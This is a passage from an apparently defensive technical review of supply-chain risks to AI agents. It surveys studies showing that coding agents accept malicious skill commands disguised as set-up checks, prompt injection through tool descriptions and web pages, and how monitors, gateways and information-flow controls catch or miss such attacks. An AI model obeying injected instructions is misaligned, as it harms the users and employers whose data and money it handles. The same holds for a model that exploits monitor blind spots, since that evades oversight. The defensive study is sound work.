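A malicious skill that passes every scanner still works only if an agent follows it. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether two coding agents would refuse to follow malicious skills. They took 471 attack commands from a public library for testing defences and had six language models describe each one as routine set-up work, which gave 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a mandatory check before starting. They then asked the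 agents to build a small web application, with every action approved automatically and a limit of 120 seconds.

| | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | gemini-3-flash | qwen3-coder-plus |
| Completed runs | 2,816 | 2,813 |
| Agent accepted the command | 95.5–96.1% | 71.6–74.0% |
| Agent accepted a command for sending data out | 95.5% | 38.5% |
| Agent recognized the danger | 0.6% | 3.4% |

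An agent "accepted" a command if it said it would run it or had run it. A separate check confirmed execution in only one of the 5,629 runs. The researchers attribute this to the time limit and the sandbox, so the acceptance rates measure willingness to comply rather than damage done.

The Qwen figure is also uncertain, because the three language models that judged the transcripts gave estimates ranging from 22% to 95%. They differed because Qwen often mentioned the command and then moved on without clearly agreeing to run it. One of the researchers labelled a sample without seeing the models' votes, which gave an estimate of 70.9%, close to the majority vote.

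When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the command or not committed to running it. The two agents together explicitly recognized a threat in only 1.99% of runs. If a scanner misses 15 of 100 malicious skills, an agent with that rate would recognize an average of 0.3 of the 15. Overlooking a command also stops an attack, but an employer can't rely on this because an agent that overlooks harmful instructions may overlook useful ones.

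The researchers regard their rates as a lower bound because every skill used the same simple disguise. It is doubtful that the rates are a lower bound, since the researchers' request told the agents to look for available skills and carry out the necessary steps without asking. In ordinary use, if an agent needs a person's approval for each command, that person could refuse.

The study did not test Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot or Cursor, and neither of the agents it did test ran on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google was already retiring Gemini CLI when the study appeared. Other agents may be more cautious, but the evidence on Claude Code is mixed. Claude Code refused both attempts that Pillar Security described but complied about half the time with Forever Security's more plausible file.

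### What a pass can certify

A better scanner could avoid many of these errors, but even a perfect one could miss some harmful components. A scan examines a component at one time and in one setting, while the component's effects depend partly on what comes later. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA passed AIR's test skill before AIR had put the harmful instructions behind the skill's link.

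Context causes a similar problem even when the skill doesn't change. An instruction to copy every finished report to a shared folder is sensible for a public brochure but would leak a personnel file. A scanner that examines only the skill must return the same result for both. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) included context-dependent attacks in SKILL-INJECT, a set of 202 pairings of an injected instruction with a task.

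Running more sandbox tests helps if a component misbehaves at random. If it does so in a share q of runs, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

```
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)
```

If a component has a 1% chance of misbehaving in each sandbox run, testers need 299 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. But if it misbehaves only when it finds a real customer's files, and the sandbox has none, no number of runs will reveal it.

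A scan can be useful without certifying anything. A scanner can flag a skill for taking instructions from an outside page, even though it can't predict what the page will contain. This would flag many harmless skills, but a reviewer could then require a fixed copy of the page. Marketplaces can also rescan skills, which can catch a change made since the last scan or a file that antivirus companies have only just identified as malicious. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that ClawHub rescans its active skills every day.

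Repeated scans reduce exposure less than the earlier formula suggests, because the formula assumes that each scan has an independent chance of detecting the problem. A scanner that misses a malicious file once will usually miss it again unless its rules have changed. If its current rules miss 15% of malicious skills, daily scans shorten exposure only to the other 85%.

Checking a component just before use leaves less time for it to change. *SkillGate* (2026) describes a program that intercepts each skill before it reaches the agent and blocks those it classifies as malicious. If an operator ran such a check every time an agent loaded a skill, an attacker who replaced an approved, harmless version with a malicious one would face another scan. To cover AIR's trick, the program would also have to open the links in the skill. A linked page could still change between the program's visit and the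 agent's, so the program should give the agent the copy it has just checked.

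## Monitoring behaviour and limiting harm

Some harmful components will pass every test before use, so operators also need defences that work during a task. A monitor is meant to detect a bad component from what it does, or from what the agent does under its influence. A limit restricts what a component can do, even if no one has noticed a problem.

The difference matters most when detection fails. In the earlier example, the travel company's server turned hostile on 9 June, and the employer disconnected it about 23 days later. A good monitor might have ended the exposure within minutes, but only if it detected the hostile behaviour. If the employer had limited the agent's payments to €2,000 a day, the agent could have paid out at most €46,000 in that time, even without monitoring. A cap of €1,500 on each payment would not have limited the total, because the server could have prompted many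 payments. Neither limit would have protected the passport numbers.

### One call through a gateway

A gateway is a program between an agent and its tools that checks, logs or blocks calls. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves much of this work to the host application. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes how the host intercepts a request, such as deleting a file, and waits for a user or a policy to approve it. A company whose staff use several applications can route them all through one gateway and apply the same rules everywhere. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) sets out such a design.

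Suppose the Lisbon agent wants to pay a €240 hotel deposit with the payment service's `send_payment` tool.

1. The gateway establishes which employee the agent is working for and attaches that employee's own credential to the call. Some companies share one credential among all staff instead. Every action then appears in the logs under the same name, and replacing a stolen credential means updating everyone's settings.
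2. It checks that the employee's role may use `send_payment` and that the tool's definition still has the approved hash. If the server has added a tool since the last review, the gateway refuses calls to it and notifies an administrator.
3. It compares the arguments with the employer's rules. The amount has to be under the cap, and the account number has to belong to an approved payee.
4. It forwards the call and scans the reply for passwords, personal data and text that looks like an instruction to the model. Only then does the model read the reply.
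5. It writes a log entry.

The gateway also adds delay and becomes a single point of failure. Its operator has to decide in advance whether calls stop or go through unchecked when the gateway fails. Stopping seems right for payments, while unchecked flight searches may be tolerable. Errico and colleagues aim for a delay users won't notice but publish no measurements. They work at Vanta, MintMCP and Darktrace, which all sell security or compliance products.

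A gateway can monitor only the calls that pass through it. The planted commands in Li and colleagues' test ran mostly in the agent's own shell, where an MCP gateway would not have detected them. Chu argues more generally that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. *MCP-DPT* (2026) compared published defences with known attacks on MCP and found that the defences focus mainly on tools. Host applications, connections and registries have less protection, possibly because developers build defences where it is easiest.

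### How a genuine tool does harm

Yang and colleagues call the use of a tool invocation, and write it as

```
Invoke(T, θ, C) → (o, Δ)
```

T is the tool and θ its arguments. C is the context of the call, including the credentials it carries and the resources it can reach. The call returns an output o and has side effects Δ, such as a payment. Even if T is the tool the employer approved, running the approved code, Δ can be harmful because of a problem with C or θ.

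C is wrong when it carries excessive permissions. Suppose the employer gives the travel agent a credential for every mailbox in the company, because this is easier than issuing one per employee. The agent then reads hidden text on a hotel page instructing it to forward recent contracts to an outside address. The mail tool works correctly, and the mail server receives a valid credential. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Excessive permissions are often the default. Errico and colleagues counted over 90 tools on GitHub's official MCP server, including one that deletes files, although many agents only need to read.

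θ can be wrong even when permissions are tight. The agent has to be able to pay the hotel, so an email giving a false account number needs to change only one argument. Yang and colleagues compare this to server-side request forgery, an older attack in which someone gets a trusted web server to send a request to an address the attacker can't reach directly.

Tool designers can give attackers less to manipulate by restricting the inputs a tool accepts. Errico and colleagues contrast `execute_sql`, which accepts any database query, with a tool that accepts only a month and a year and returns the revenue for that month. An injected instruction could make the agent request the wrong month from the narrower tool, but could not use that tool to get the customer list.

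### Three kinds of monitor

The simplest monitors apply fixed rules. A rule might flag any call that mentions a folder of saved keys, or more than 100 calls in a minute. Rules are fast and predictable, but somebody has to anticipate the attack.

Other monitors compare an agent's behaviour with its past behaviour. Errico and colleagues suggest recording which tools each role normally uses, in what order, at what times and with how much data, then raising an alert when behaviour departs from the pattern. This could catch a travel-booking agent that exports a customer database at night. It would probably have missed postmark-mcp, because the agent made its usual calls and the extra copy went out through the same email service. Uncompromised agents also vary a lot in their behaviour, since a new task can require a new sequence of tools. Errico and colleagues list better models of normal agent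 behaviour as an open problem and give no detection rates.

A third kind of monitor uses a second AI model as a judge. *MCP-Guard* (2025), by Xing, Qi and colleagues, combines one with checks that need less computation. Fixed rules first block obvious attacks. A small trained classifier then examines the rest, followed by a language model that outputs "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". If the output is "unsure", the system uses the classifier's score.

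The test set had about 430 malicious items and 621 harmless ones. The paper does not report how many harmless items each monitor flagged, but its other results are enough to calculate this.

| Monitor | Malicious items found | Harmless items flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Guard, rules only | 38.9% | 4 of 621 | 2 ms |
| MCP-Guard, classifier only | 93.5% | 14 of 621 | 55 ms |
| MCP-Guard, all stages with GPT-4o-mini | 99.5% | 40 of 621 | 506 ms |
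| MCP-Scan, from Invariant Labs | 85.6% | 1 of 621 | 613 ms |

The full version of MCP-Guard detected nearly all the attacks but also flagged 6.4% of the harmless items. The harmless items were tool descriptions and the attacks used the same format, so the results are better evidence about screening tool definitions than about judging live calls. The classifier had also trained on other items from the same collection, which probably made the test easier than real use.

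*VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checks the actions an agent plans to take. Before reading any tool's text, a model turns the user's request into constraints. For a travel request, these might allow payments to businesses but not to private individuals. Another step rewrites tool descriptions and replies as neutral statements, removing any commands. The agent then proposes several courses of action, and a verifier rejects those that break the constraints or do not serve the request.

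The researchers tested Vigil on 959 attacks placed in tool definitions, results and error messages.

| | Qwen3-max | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, no defence | 74% | 59% |
| Attacks that succeeded, Vigil | 8% | 12% |
| Tasks completed when not under attack, no defence | 80% | 65% |
| Tasks completed when not under attack, Vigil | 74% | 41% |

The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but the drop in completed tasks, especially with Gemini, suggests that Vigil blocks a good deal of legitimate work. It was weakest against tools that were merely described as better versions of others. These attacks still succeeded in 24% of cases with Qwen and 38% with Gemini. To save time, Vigil stores courses of action it has approved and reuses them. An operator would need to clear that store whenever a tool changed, or Vigil could apply an old approval to the changed tool.

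Yang and colleagues object that a judging model has to read the same tainted text as the agent, so an attacker can manipulate both. The objection applies directly to the last stage of MCP-Guard, where a model reads a tool description and judges whether it is safe. The 99.5% detection rate does not show that this model would resist such manipulation, because the test items came from existing collections and from GPT-4, not from attackers trying to fool that particular model.

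Vigil partly addresses this problem, because its constraints come from the user's request alone. When the researchers removed the constraints, the success rate of attacks on Qwen rose from 8% to 15%. Removing the rewriting step raised it to 24%, and removing the verifier raised it to 45%. Separating the judge from hostile text therefore helps, although the model that does the rewriting still has to read that text.

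Yang and colleagues would keep a judge but not rely on it alone. Their proposed judge, a supervisor isolated from the agent, would examine each planned call, its arguments and the origin of the text behind it. They also propose tracking untrusted text, which would block sensitive actions whatever the judge concludes. They have not built or tested this combination.

### Alerts when attacks are rare

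The rarity of attacks is an even bigger problem for monitors than for scanners, because monitors check calls, which far outnumber the components that scanners check. Suppose a company's agents make a million calls a day, of which ten are malicious, and its monitor detects 99% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Each day the monitor would flag about ten malicious calls and about 5,000 harmless ones.

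```
true alerts  = 0.99  × 10       ≈ 10
false alerts = 0.005 × 999,990  ≈ 5,000
```

Only about one alert in 500 is correct. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each, a day's alerts take 167 hours, the work of about 21 people. Blocking every flagged call automatically would save that labour but interrupt 5,000 legitimate actions a day.

For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 calls. Current tests are far too small to show whether a monitor achieves that. A monitor that flagged none of 621 harmless items could still plausibly have a false-alarm rate as high as 0.5%.

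Operators can reduce false alerts by monitoring fewer calls. Suppose only 20,000 of the million calls spend money, delete something or send data outside the company, and these include all ten malicious calls. If the same monitor checked only those 20,000, it would raise about 100 false alerts a day. Requiring two monitors to agree would leave about 25 false alerts from the full million calls if their mistakes were independent. In practice their mistakes will overlap, because an unusual but legitimate call is likely to trigger both.

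### Permissions, credentials and isolation

Limits work even when attacks are rare, because they don't depend on distinguishing malicious calls from harmless ones. The oldest limit is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The travel agent needs to read one calendar, search for flights and pay approved hotels and airlines. It does not need to delete calendars, and if it lacks that permission, no injected text can make it do so.

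A credential that expires after ten minutes is useless to a thief who finds it in a log the next day, but it gives little protection against immediate use, as the TanStack attack showed. Credentials should therefore be short-lived and also restrict what the holder can do. If the payment service issued a credential that could pay only a named hotel and no more than €240, a payment to a false account number would fail even if the gateway missed the error.

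Isolation limits what a component can reach on the machine where it runs. Errico and colleagues recommend running every MCP server in a container, which is a sealed-off environment. Files in the container should be read-only by default, and it should have network access only to approved addresses. It should not inherit passwords or keys from the host computer. These measures would have made it much harder for the malicious Paperclip instructions to collect credentials, if the agent's own shell had also been isolated.

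But a sandbox with fixed rules has to allow whatever the task needs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, an injected instruction can make it send out private data in a plausible message. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting trade-off at Microsoft in *Flowsh*. They ran 17 office tasks and 19 attacks three times each with GPT-6.2 Sol, and assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes once it has read the hostile text. Flowsh, their own system, tracks untrusted data. The table shows results with no human approval.

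| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Office tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no restrictions | 51 of 51 | 94% |
| Typical sandbox | 3 of 39 | 76% |
| Strict sandbox | 0 of 39 | 47% |
| Flowsh | 0 of 40 | 59% |

The typical sandbox protected important configuration files and allowed access only to common websites. The three successful attacks were all runs of one scenario, in which the agent wrote a code editor settings file that the sandbox had not protected.

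### Human approval

Gaire and colleagues describe human approval as the main defence in MCP, and often the only one. How well it works depends on how carefully people read what they approve. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users accept about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. The high acceptance rate does not by itself show carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless, but the declining attention is a problem.

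Kim and colleagues tried to limit approval requests to the cases that need them. Their system, Flowsh, holds back a command's file changes until it has checked them, and applies the safe ones without asking. If a change might be unsafe, Flowsh shows the user which protected files would change. It cannot undo a web request, so it blocks risky requests before they are sent and lets the agent ask for permission to retry.

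On the office tasks, Flowsh asked for approval 1.2 times per completed task, compared with 6.7 for the nearly unrestricted set-up when it asked about every action it could not guarantee to be safe. In 39 of 45 attacks, the first approval request the user would have seen was for the attack itself. With approvals, Flowsh completed 88% of the tasks and the nearly unrestricted set-up completed 96%.

This test used a simulated approver instead of people. The approver refused every action the attack had influenced and accepted all others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether fewer, more detailed requests lead real users to better decisions.

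### Tracking untrusted data

Flowsh decides when to ask by using information-flow control, a method that labels data and restricts where it can go. One label records whether the data comes from a trusted source. Another records who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both may read it:

```
trusted(x + y) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)
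readers(x + y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
```

Suppose the Lisbon agent reads the traveller's calendar, which is trusted but private, and then a public hotel review, which is not trusted. Its context is now untrusted and private. A common rule allows the agent to send data only if the context is trusted or the recipient is allowed to read everything in it. The agent can still write to the traveller, but it can no longer contact an unknown website. The rule applies whatever the review contains, so it does not depend on a model recognizing an attack.

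Opening a web page can send data, because the address can carry information. Kim and colleagues mention OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but wrote to a public wiki and communicated with other agents.

If an agent reads everything directly, one untrusted sentence restricts what it can do for the rest of the task. Designers avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. They build on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and calls tools while a second, quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text.

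CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, develops this pattern. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it works in four steps:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task.
2. A separate program, the interpreter, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, such as a hotel's price, the quarantined model extracts it. The interpreter stores the value with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
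4. Before each call, a policy examines the tool, the arguments and their records, and allows or refuses the call.

An injected instruction in a hotel review can corrupt the price but cannot add a step to the plan. But the agent has to plan before it has read any data. If the user asks it to do whatever tasks an email lists, the planning model cannot determine which tools it will need.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, describes FIDES, a system that lets the planning model keep making decisions during the task. FIDES stores untrusted results in variables and gives that model only the variables' names. The planning model can query the quarantined model for a restricted answer, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer leaves almost no room for an injected instruction, although a hostile email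 can still cause a wrong answer.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks and a set of injection attacks. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. However, FIDES completed far fewer tasks when tested without attacks.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
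|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Hiding untrusted text recovered much of the performance lost to the policies, except in travel, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. OpenAI's o1 handled them better, so some of the loss reflects the weakness of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers labelled as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used, so the labels fitted the test unusually well. An employer would have to choose labels without knowing which fields the next attack will use.

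CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without a defence. Lin and colleagues, who were comparing CaMeL with their own system, found a much larger drop in task completion in a harder environment with 496 tools. CaMeL completed 47% of tasks with Qwen3-max, compared with 80% for an undefended agent, and 31% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 65%.

Security controls still reduce task completion in later systems. Without approvals, Flowsh completed 59% of office tasks with a much newer model. It completed all 24 runs of tasks that involved only untrusted data, only private data or neither, but just 6 of the 27 runs of tasks that involved both, such as booking a trip around a private calendar. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested limits on the authority that agents pass to one another. It reported a loss of 8.6 percentage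 points on AgentDojo with simulated human approval, close to Flowsh's loss of 7.9 points with a simulated approver. On this evidence, strict tracking reduces task completion only slightly if a reliable person is available to handle exceptions, and much more if the agent works alone.

Flowsh was also slower, taking 0.4 to 1 second per command compared with under 0.1 seconds for the nearly unrestricted set-up, and completed tasks took 17–34% longer. Most users would probably accept this for a task that already takes a minute.

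The most important limitation for supply-chain risk is that FIDES and Flowsh both treat tool descriptions as trusted. If the travel company rewrites the description of `search_flights`, the new text reaches the planning model with a trusted label. Lin and colleagues' test of CaMeL shows how much this can matter. None of the attacks hidden in data succeeded, but 25–28% of those in tool definitions, results and error messages did. About 45% succeeded when the hostile text was a direct order in a tool's description. An operator who relies on information-flow control therefore also needs to pin tool definitions, or treat any changed definition as untrusted until someone has reviewed it.

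Labels can also miss influence that leaves no visible trace, as when an agent restates a hostile page's advice in its own words. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tracking methods, concludes that such influence can cause harm even when no hostile text reaches the final action. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) criticizes FIDES for following data from source to destination without examining how it affected the model's reasoning, and proposes a tracker that also looks for similar meaning. Flowsh uses a cruder method. It marks everything a command writes with the labels of everything the command has read, so many harmless files end up with an untrusted label. It stores the labels with the files, which preserves them for later sessions.

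### Tracing an incident to a component

When a limit fails or an alert turns out to be real, someone has to find the component responsible. Errico and colleagues recommend that each log entry record the user, the time, the session, the original request, the tool, its server and arguments, the full reply, and the data sources involved. They also recommend including any reasoning the model makes available and hiding passwords and personal data.

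That is enough to reconstruct what the agent did, but the tool's name does not identify the version that was in use. For a supply-chain investigation, the entry also needs the hash of the tool definition, the version of any local package, the model's exact name, and the hashes of the skills, instruction files and memories in the context. An entry for the passport example might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

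```json
{
  "time": "2026-06-09T14:20:07Z",
  "user": "traveller-18",
  "session": "7c1e",
  "model": "example-model-2026-05-12",
  "server": "travel.example",
  "tool": "search_flights",
  "definition_hash": "91ab…07de",
  "arguments": {"from": "BER", "to": "LIS", "passport": "[hidden]"},
  "reply": "stored separately, hash 5d02…c1f9",
  "also_in_context": ["business-travel skill 3f20…", "hotel page a81c…"],
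  "decision": "allowed",
  "previous_entry": "e40b…55c2"
}
```

With such entries, the employer could search for the new hash on 1 July, see that it was first used at 14:20 on 9 June, and list every later call that might have exposed a passport number. A company that used postmark-mcp could likewise list the emails it had sent with version 1.0.16, even though the calls looked normal.

The last field holds the previous entry's hash, which exposes most tampering. Someone who controls the gateway could still rebuild the chain of hashes, so the operator should regularly send the latest hash to a separate system. Complete logs are also large and sensitive. At 10 kilobytes per entry, a million calls a day produce 10 gigabytes of logs, including copies of private replies. Errico and colleagues suggest keeping recent entries where investigators can search them quickly and moving older ones to cheaper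 storage.

A log can show that a hotel page was in the context before a harmful payment, but not that the page caused it. If the log holds the full context, an investigator can run the same step many times with and without the page, in an isolated copy with no real payments. If the agent attempts the payment in 30 of 50 runs with the page and in none without it, the page is almost certainly part of the cause. This test needs the same version of the model, which an outside provider may have withdrawn by the time the investigation starts.

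## Keeping an inventory and an assurance case current

To prevent incidents when a component changes, an employer has to find every conclusion that relied on the old version. This requires a current list of components and a record of which conclusions depend on each one.

### What a change does to an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system meets a stated requirement. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers have long used such cases for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. For the Lisbon agent, the employer might make these two claims, with invented figures:

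| | Payment claim | Booking claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent pays only approved payees | At least 95% of its hotel bookings follow the travel rules |
| Argument | Every payment passes through the gateway, which refuses other payees | Results on typical trips predict results on new ones |
| Evidence | A review of the agent's credentials, and 500 refused test payments | 388 correct bookings in 400 simulated trips |
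| Depends on | The gateway, the list of payees and the payment tool | The model, the business-travel skill, and the hotel search and booking tools |

If the model's provider substitutes a new version, the booking claim is unsupported until someone repeats the 400 simulated trips, which tested the old model. The payment claim still stands, because the gateway refuses an unapproved payee whichever model makes the request. If the payment service instead moves the account number to a field the gateway doesn't check, the payment claim loses its support, but the booking claim is probably unaffected.

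According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), traditional assurance cases assume that the system and its evidence are fairly stable and that people manage the changes. These assumptions are less reliable for agents. An AI tool may have selected or summarized the evidence, and changes may come faster than people can revise the case by hand. The paper still counts assurance cases among the most important methods for such systems.

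An assurance case can also fail when no component has changed. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) distinguishes technical events, which can change the evidence, from policy events, which can change how people interpret it. If the employer raises the required share of correct bookings from 95% to 98%, the same 388 successes no longer support the claim.

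### How soon something changes

Suppose an agent has 12 components, and each has a 5% chance of changing on any given day, independently of the others. These numbers are invented. The chance that all n components stay the same for d days, if each changes with daily probability r, is

```
P(no change) = (1 − r)^(n·d)
             = 0.95^(12·7) = 0.95^84 ≈ 0.013
```

The agent therefore has a 54% chance of going a day without a component changing, and about a 1.3% chance of going a week. If a full set of tests takes three days, there is an 84% chance that at least one component will change before the tests finish.

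Real components may change much more slowly. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* measured a rate of change of about 3.32% in 30 days for catalogue descriptions. At that rate, 12 components would have a 91% chance of all staying the same for a week but only a 0.7% chance of all staying the same for a year, so an agent reviewed annually would almost certainly differ from the one approved the year before.

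The formula also assumes that changes are independent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent's components may come from different providers with independent update cycles, which makes the assumption a reasonable starting point. But a flaw in a package that several suppliers use could prompt them all to update at once. Changes would then cluster, leaving more quiet weeks than the formula predicts.

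Recording what each claim depends on helps more than estimating the rate more accurately. At the invented 5% rate, if a claim depends on only three of the 12 components, there is a 34% chance that none of them will change in a week.

### Bills of materials for AI systems

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, to supplement the general elements for software. SecurityWeek lists seven groups of fields: metadata, models, performance indicators, infrastructure, security properties, system-level properties and datasets. The guidance describes the components "used in building an AI system", which would not obviously include a skill or package that an agent downloads during a task. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects the document to change as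 AI develops.

In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in other countries issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which replaces a US document from 2021. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*, the new elements apply to all software, including AI software and software as a service. An employer could cite them when asking the travel company for a list of what its remote MCP server runs on. The employer cannot inspect the server, so it would still have to trust the company's list.

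No finished standard covers the components an agent picks up as it works. OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX*, which adapts the CycloneDX format to agents, is marked as work in progress. CycloneDX has announced version 2.0, which would record an agent's declared behaviour, such as the tools it may call and where it needs human approval, alongside its observed behaviour. The agent could write the record itself for others to verify. Verification would matter most after an attack, when the agent might be following the attacker's instructions.

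### Inventories designed for agents

Researchers have proposed several inventories to fill this gap. Chu and *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* extend the conventional list of parts, while *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) focuses on what an agent has permission to do. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) and *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describe records of individual runs.

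| Inventory | Source | Main fields | When to record them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Bill of Materials | Chu | Model and version, origin and hash of the main instructions, starting memory, tools and their permissions, software packages | When the agent loads its components |
| Agent Skill Bill of Materials | *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* | Each skill's version, hash, permissions, dependencies, trust score and known flaws | When someone installs the skills |
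| AgentRiskBOM | Dutta and Moharir | Tools, credentials, memory, degree of autonomy, approval rules and logging | Before each release |
| Skill-BOM | *Harnessing Agent Skills* | Skills installed, offered to the agent, activated and excluded | For each run |
| Agent-BOM | Li, Zhang and colleagues | Models, tools, skills and memory, linked to the agent's goals, context, reasoning and actions | During each run |

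The difference between installed and activated skills matters after an incident. If 60 skills are on an employee's machine and one turns out to be malicious, an installation list shows only that it might have affected the Lisbon booking. A Skill-BOM would show whether the agent loaded it for that task. The drawback is the work of linking records from the loader, the settings and the run itself.

Closed models are a problem for any inventory because customers cannot hash weights they do not have. Chu proposes that the provider issue a certificate tying the model's name to one fixed version of its interface, much as a website's certificate ties a domain name to a key. This would help only if the provider kept its promise to leave that version unchanged. Chu has not built a prototype. Koi Security discovered postmark-mcp without such an inventory, so Chu's claim that attacks like it are "structurally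 undetectable" without one is too strong.

The Context Bill of Materials is at an even earlier stage. *Agentic AI and the Software Supply Chain*, a blog post, proposes that it track the tools an agent selects, the code and services those tools bring in, and any other agents or MCP servers involved. The post does not list the fields it would contain or report a test of it.

### Trials of agent inventories

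Dutta and Moharir filled in AgentRiskBOM records for 13 open-source agents. They then made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or turning off logging. Their program compared the old and new versions and correctly identified all 33 changes.

This shows that the software works, but success was almost certain because the changes were edits to the fields that the program compares. A supplier's undeclared change would not appear in the record until someone updated it. If the travel company altered `search_flights` on 9 June and nobody regenerated the record, the program would have no new record to compare. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations.

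Filling in the records did show that incidents involving the agents would be hard to reconstruct. Dutta and Moharir scored the agents on features that would help an investigator do this, such as logs and hashes of tool definitions. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, and agents that retrieve documents averaged 21.0. The researchers chose the weights in the score themselves, so the low level is more informative than the exact numbers.

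Li, Zhang and colleagues tested a record that needs fewer declarations. They wrote a plugin for OpenClaw that collected its settings, logs and intermediate states and assembled them into a graph. In one of four staged attacks, they installed a weather skill that secretly read local files and sent them away. The graph connected the skill to the weather request that triggered it and to the file access that followed. An auditor could trace this path back to the source or forward to the damage.

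The researchers knew what they had planted and where, and four case studies are too few to estimate the rate of missed attacks or false alarms. The graph also has gaps wherever the agent's software does not expose what it loaded or stored in memory. A company would need to test it for months on ordinary work to find out whether auditors could use it without already knowing what to look for.

Even a complete record of tools would leave out much of what Yang and colleagues call the data chain. An inventory can list the hotel search tool in advance, but it can record the pages the tool returns only as the agent reads them.

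### Deciding which evidence survives

A list of changed components doesn't tell the employer which tests to repeat. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, addresses this with an Evidence Validity Register. Each entry names a claim, the test that supports it, and the exact model, instructions, tools and permissions used in the test. It also gives an owner, a review date and the components on which the evidence depends. The response to a change depends on its size and on how much the evidence relies on the component:

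| Size of the change | Evidence relies on it critically | Evidence relies on it partly | Evidence barely relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | None | None |
| Minor | Retest | Review | None |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the agent's existing approval until a set deadline, but not new decisions. Evidence marked "invalid" no longer supports the claim. If the register lists no dependencies for a test, any change larger than a patch requires a retest, so leaving the field blank does not save work.

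These defaults would be dangerous if the employer judged the size of a change by the supplier's version number. The malicious release of postmark-mcp went from 1.0.15 to 1.0.16, which looks like a patch. Under the table's defaults, a patch would require a review at most, and nothing if the evidence did not depend critically on the package. Changing "after" to "before" in the description of `book_flight` is also a tiny edit, but it could make the agent pay without approval.

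*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests looking at interfaces instead. An update that keeps to the agreed interface may need only local checks, while a change to the boundary between components may invalidate several claims. The paper notes that rules for this still need to be developed. The approach works better for benign updates than malicious ones, because a wallpaper tool can start stealing documents without changing its interface.

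Classifying a change by its possible consequences is safer, but those consequences are easy to underestimate. Invariant Labs used a seemingly unimportant fact-of-the-day tool to steal WhatsApp messages, because the tool's description entered the same context as the messaging tool's. If a component can add text to the context of the model that makes decisions, a change to that component could lead to any action the agent has permission to take. The employer can treat the change as minor only if something outside the model prevents the serious actions.

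Small changes can also add up. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends claims that compare a new configuration with the previous one, supported by regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. But if each version is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates can make the system ten points worse without breaking the rule. The employer should therefore also compare each version with the one it originally approved. Srivastava's register does not model this accumulation and leaves organizations to set their own limit.

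Srivastava, an independent researcher, works through the method with an invented refund agent and acknowledges that nobody has validated the register empirically. A useful trial would apply it to a real agent's update history, repeat every test after every change, and count how often the register had wrongly kept old evidence.

### What should trigger a retest

An employer could decide in advance which events require new evidence and which tests to run:

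| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A tool definition no longer matches its approved hash | Read the new definition and repeat the tests for every claim that depends on the tool |
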